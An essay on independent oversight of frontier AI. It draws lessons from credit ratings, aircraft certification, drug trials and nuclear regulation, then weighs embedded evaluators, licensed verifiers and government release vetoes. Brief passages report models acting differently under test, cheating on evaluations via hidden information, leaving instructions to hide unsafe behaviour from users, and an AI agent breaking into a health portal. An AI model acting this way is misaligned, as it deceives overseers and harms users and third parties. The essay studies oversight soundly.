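Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* (Panchuk, 2011) summarised a Senate investigation, which concluded that the agencies had come to depend on Wall Street firms for new business. Revenue at the three largest agencies doubled between 2002 and 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

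Staff at Moody's and Standard & Poor's warned about the mortgage market in internal documents that the Senate panel published, but the companies failed to act, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety staff understood a risk but executives with commercial targets made the decision.

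*Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, by Rusch, recounts that the commission called the failures of credit rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four of its ten members dissented. The commission also blamed public authorities, finding that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, and that the government had let financial firms pick their preferred regulator. Firms can therefore shop for a lenient judge even when the judges are public officials.

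The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased government supervision of the rating agencies, but issuers still paid for their own ratings. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, much as Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the United States never adopted it. Regulators still worry about the conflict of interest. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reported that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, was concerned about "ratings shopping" in private lending.

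Making the buyer pay for the rating may not be enough either. American life insurers now hold about $478 billion of investments with private ratings, which the agency shows only to the party that paid for them. The insurer pays and has reason to want the truth about its own investment, but a better rating also lets it hold less capital against losses. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper, estimates from later defaults that these ratings were about one notch too generous overall, and three notches too generous among investments rated as relatively safe. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus. Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital* reports that a separate study by researchers at Columbia also found that private ratings understate risk. KBRA's *Private Credit* questions that study's evidence, though KBRA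 is a rating agency with an obvious interest. If the estimates are right, the problem is letting a party that gains from a favourable answer choose the judge, and that party can be the customer.

### Boeing and borrowed inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But the manufacturer's managers decide these employees' pay and promotion.

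Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session.

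A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not passed that result to the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, which illustrates the value of a second judge less close to the manufacturer.

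Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, forbids managers to interfere with them, and stops the FAA from delegating certain safety-critical decisions until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The results so far are mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect staff better, but that managers could still retaliate against them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing error, so it is weak evidence of how well the new law works for certifying designs. The FAA limited production after the accident, and in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for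 individual aircraft.

### Drug trials and the choice of question

Drug companies fund many of the trials that test their own products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, published a review by Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers comparing trials with and without industry funding. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if half of independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64% of industry-funded trials would.

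Obviously sloppy methods don't explain the difference, because the industry trials scored about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But a company can also favour its own drug by choosing a weak competitor, giving the competitor at an unsuitable dose, or publishing only the results it likes. Heres and colleagues found in 2006 that when companies paid for trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of cases, even when different companies were comparing the same drugs. An AI developer that designs its own safety tests has similar choices, such as which dangerous tasks to include and how hard to push the model to complete them.

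A regulator that sees every trial can correct part of this. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials of antidepressants submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as disappointing. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had.

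In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. The FDA applied the new standard to products already on the market, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, meaning that companies had been selling them without good evidence that they did what the label claimed.

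Requiring proof before sale has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients on balance, though other economists disputed his method. Since 1992, companies have also paid fees that fund much of the FDA's work on drugs. That creates some dependence on the industry, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't pay another American agency for a more favorable one. Publication of trial results has improved. Congress expanded the public register of trials in 2007, and in 2022 Turner and colleagues found that selective publication was less common for newer antidepressants than for older ones but had not disappeared.

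### A regulator with two jobs

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and keep it safe, so it had a producer's conflict of interest even though it was a government agency. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of neglecting safety, and hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of its own experts had doubts their superiors had not welcomed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its promotional work to one new agency and its regulatory work to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

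The split did not immediately change how the regulator behaved, partly because many of the same people stayed in the same jobs. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the new agency still sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. In 2001 the agency let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection. During the inspection the next year, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

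The agency has also faced the opposite complaint, that it made new reactors too slow and expensive to build. No American commercial reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but it is hard to say how much the 1974 split contributed to that. The precedent is a warning to any government that wants its companies to win the AI race and also wants to decide whether their models are safe.

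### When producers policed each other

Nuclear power also provides one of the best examples of self-regulation. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visited each plant roughly every two years and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where a bad grade was embarrassing. It could also raise the plant's insurance premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The government tightened its rules in the same period, so INPO can't take all the credit.

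Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the industry believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. Utilities also had little reason to hide good practices from one another, since most had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. And a government regulator could act when persuasion failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left.

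The US chemical industry launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

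Frontier developers meet only some of INPO's conditions. There are few developers, and a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws for all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and useful safety information can also be a trade secret, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review. No American regulator has routine power to shut down a training run. Common standards of the kind Amodei proposes might work better if a regulator had that power.

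### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation and medicine have a great advantage over AI because people broadly agree on what to measure. Regulators expect a system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Drug trials count deaths, heart attacks or days in hospital. Both industries have decades of records to compare with their predictions.

Similar confidence about AI would be hard to obtain. If testers run a system *n* times under realistic conditions without a disaster, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million tests without one. A new model may behave differently from the last, so testers would have to repeat much of this work for each model. A developer may release several models in the ten months or so that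 the FDA usually takes to review a new drug. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is especially difficult if a model can detect that it is being tested.

These differences are a stronger argument against copying the FAA or the FDA exactly than against outside judgement in general. The auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and standard instruments, and they still reported what their clients wanted. Evidence about AI is more ambiguous, which would make such bias harder to catch. Modern randomised drug trials only became common after the FDA had gained the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market, and the 1962 law gave companies a strong reason to run them. Waiting for good tests before creating an outside judge might therefore delay those tests.

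*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies, and that other industries' experience justifies scepticism about companies "checking their own homework". Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more demand for audits. But the paper also concedes that the most thorough kinds of audit it describes, including one that could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

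That limit matters because a poor outside judge can be worse than none. Investors who would have examined a bank's own claims about its mortgages relied on the agencies' top ratings instead. A certificate for an AI model could likewise encourage hospitals and governments to check the model less carefully, even if the test behind it was weak. An outside judge should therefore say how uncertain it is and have the power to refuse approval when the evidence is too weak.

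Gujarat's reforms would also need adapting. Random assignment works well with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and each would be repeatedly assigned to the same few developers. Re-checks would be more useful for tests a second team can repeat, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, than for judgements such as whether it would behave well in situations nobody has tried. A central fund may be the easiest part to adopt, because it doesn't depend on having many auditors and developers or on agreed measurements. Any scheme of licensed verifiers, private bodies that a government authorises to certify AI developers, would have to settle who chooses the verifier and who pays it.

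## Can outside evaluators judge independently?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluating a frontier model doesn't require a licence, but evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything the public can't. Most are small non-profits, and until recently they worked in what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

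Evaluators' most familiar job is testing models. OpenAI says outside groups tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its supervisors, plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

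Other evaluations look at how a company behaves, and depend heavily on its cooperation. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful even if the company makes no threats.

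### How much an audit can establish

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Some audits justify much more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor has been able to establish:

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
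- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and assesses risk across the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of the company's relevant systems, procedures and risks. Nobody can yet do this.
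- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important. Nobody can do this yet either.

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts to evade supervision. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on examples the company supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read records of past failures and interview the engineers. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to know that the company had neither deleted the worst failures from those records nor supplied a better monitor than the one it uses.

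Brundage and colleagues warn that even a good audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review. A team that visits once a year can't easily work this way, which is one of the better arguments for embedding evaluators in the company.

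### The promise and the two agreements

Under the plan Amodei published in September, embedded evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

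Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Talks with Anthropic seem to have moved quickly after that.

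Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described the terms. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the details. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and is due to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

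| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo, plus staff from METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. | Some unreleased models, code, data and monitoring records, as each assessment requires. Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. |
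| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo, in what OpenAI calls a first phase |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free of charge | The same for METR. OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power. |
| Right to publish | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. | Assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. |
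| Power to stop a model | None | None |

METR is the only evaluator with these terms at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after the review. Starting evaluators in the lowest tier lets the company build trust with unfamiliar organisations, but it also means a new evaluator has to please Anthropic before it can publish without approval.

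### Why critics call OpenAI's version a retreat

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how evaluators may talk to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work.

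Apollo's access also covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or because it can't easily provide it, but it has agreed not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could check the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm her claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn what she said.

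OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also lets METR set its own priorities and decide what to search for when assessing the large training run. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and welcomes the scheme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he says it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which the companies had signed in September, and did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made about two weeks before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's reference to the accord, which did not specify how independent reviews should work.

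On these terms, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to what its chief executive promised. Its weak point is redaction. Evidence that shows how dangerous a model is can also help a rival build one. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the information about its automated research that METR had found most useful. METR can object to a redaction, but readers then have to decide which organisation to believe without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The regulator could then at least judge whether the redacted material supported the conclusion.

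### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a 1 October statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation,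 said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang wrote that other employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI replied more fully on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter to the company's safety leaders. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to argue about the details in public. It agreed with the letter that developers needed to preserve their ability to monitor frontier models, and said it remained committed to embedding outside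 assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against someone it finds difficult. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI has since signed an agreement with METR, which counts against that fear, but when the terms came out, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

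The dismissals could weaken evaluations even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who is unsure what counts as a forbidden disclosure has a strong reason to say nothing. The approved list adds to this problem because anyone not on it must let the company know before discussing a worry properly with Apollo. In an open letter, evaluators have asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

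### Small evaluators and rich developers

METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and it is more careful about its funding than most organisations would be. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. But METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR's head, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that several companies have let it use their models for general research even when it was not evaluating them.

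Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR holds no shares in Anthropic and seems to be financially independent of it. Operational independence is harder, because METR's embedded staff use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal systems, and METR can't evaluate a private model that Anthropic won't show it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

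Evaluators that refuse the companies' money can still have financial links to them. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR has a conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has given an Anthropic stake to a non-profit and also funds foundations that Bass says support METR. Protos reported the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of those foundations, said the shares did not go to his organisation. Such an indirect link is weak evidence of bias, and METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. It would still be better for evaluators to disclose these links themselves than for outsiders to have to find them. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer, in either direction.

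METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos. That is a lot for a small non-profit, but Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, or about 70 times METR's new commitments. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. The work may well make models safer, but a company that helps to debug a training run is badly placed to judge whether OpenAI should have continued the run.

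Outside evaluators may be shorter of staff than of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that access like an employee's also means as much material as employees produce, so six people who must also design their own tests would leave much of it unreviewed. He would still rather have the six than nobody. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

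### Would licensed verifiers do better?

A government could give evaluators more independence without doing all the evaluation itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Each AI developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fails. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would bring private money and technical skill into work that governments find difficult.

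Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a related idea that it calls independent verification organisations. It backed a Californian bill, SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, with each designation lasting a renewable three years. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping the risks from the models it certified acceptably low, and the attorney general could have revoked its designation if the plan proved inadequate. It would also have had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements, and report every year to the attorney general and the legislature. Certification would have been voluntary for developers, but it would have helped them defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

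Another Californian bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits covered by the bill, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. It did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. California's existing frontier AI law makes large developers disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

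Keller Scholl, a critic of licensed verifiers, argues that if verifiers compete for developers' business, they will compete to be quick and cheap. Suppose one verifier takes 12 weeks and finds 90% of dangerous flaws, while another takes two weeks and finds 60%. If each week of delay costs the developer $50 million, the careful verifier costs it an extra $500 million. If one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, then in 3% of releases the careful verifier would catch a flaw that the quick one would miss. A developer that counted only its own costs would choose the careful verifier only if missing a flaw would cost it more than about $17 billion ($500 million divided by 0.03). Legal protection for certified models would reduce what a missed flaw costs the developer, making the quick verifier more attractive.

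Hadfield and Clark answer that the government sets the required result, so regulators can save money only on how they reach it, and a regulator that cuts corners loses its licence. Faster checks can also help safety somewhat, because a company is more likely to repeat a check after every update if the check takes days rather than months. These replies are reasonable where failures are common, because the government will soon notice a verifier whose customers have hundreds of minor accidents a year. But a verifier that misses catastrophic flaws may have a perfect record until the first catastrophe.

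The government would therefore need to check verifiers' work before anything went wrong. It could give a second team the same model, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor as banks did for credit ratings. A public body could go further and choose the verifier for each developer. That would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, but it would also remove the competition for developers' approval, which Scholl has good reason to fear.

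### What a good evaluation leaves open

A licence can't make up for tests that don't work. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. According to Business Standard, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. A good score may therefore reflect cheating and leave unknown whether the model can do the task. OpenAI also reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Evaluators can investigate such behaviour, but they have no established way to show that they have found all of it.

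When evaluators find a problem, the company can decide what to do about it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute was unable to verify the final version, and that OpenAI had no duty to wait until it could. The safeguards may have been good, but OpenAI released the model before the institute could test them again.

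Embedded evaluators would probably have more time. Their reports can have consequences when someone else has the power to act on them, such as a customer who might cancel a contract or a regulator who might open an investigation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what he said were dozens of other incidents that showed a loss of control. Courts can order a company to produce evidence and pay penalties, while METR can only ask for evidence, publish its findings and object to what it was not shown.

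Evaluators would also need to be accountable to somebody if they gained a veto. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". The aim is sincere, but the public can't summon METR's leaders, overturn a finding or replace the people who made it. METR's donors and directors have more influence over it than any voter does. This lack of public accountability would matter a great deal if six researchers at a non-profit could stop a model that millions of people wanted to use. It matters little while METR only gives advice, because others can respond to a mistaken report with a better one.

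Even with more people and better tests, evaluators would see only part of society's readiness. OpenAI's first assessments all concern its models and their safeguards, so the assessors could finish them all without learning whether hospitals had fixed the software those models can attack.

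## Should governments have the power to stop a release?

An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can tell the developer or publish the finding. A government can respond with fines, court orders and, if the law allows it, a ban. As of December 2026, however, a developer can release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without government approval.

| Arrangement | Position in December 2026 | Does it give anyone a veto before release? |
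|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August | No. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval first. |
| Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No |
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
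| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House of Representatives | Apparently only when a catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in Congress | No. Developers would have to be able to shut their own systems down. |
| Senate draft on frontier AI | Under negotiation in September | Yes |

### Powers in Europe, tests in America and Britain

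The European Union has the strongest written powers. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could do so. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

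A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which gives officials some warning of a release. But the Commission must find grounds to intervene, and the developer can release the model in the meantime. No fine or restriction against a frontier developer has become public in the first four months of enforcement.

The Commission may also not hear about problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the duty to report depends on how lawyers read one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's June break-in at an Australian government health portal. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of that break-in in August and notified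 the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing. She objected that CAISI looks mainly at national security and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent judge. PPC Land reported that President Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up a review of frontier models before release, but this is also voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more models than most governments have, and it too needs the developers' consent.

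New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the final law. Even under the ban, developers would have made the first judgement about whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued them afterwards.

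The White House Accord calls on companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an external auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said would be each company's own board. A board could stop a release after a damning audit, but it already had that power before the accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not settle its members or powers.

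### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government has nevertheless stopped a model, using a law written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day.

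Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said they had offered only verbal evidence, and that a demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, almost no developer could release a new frontier model.

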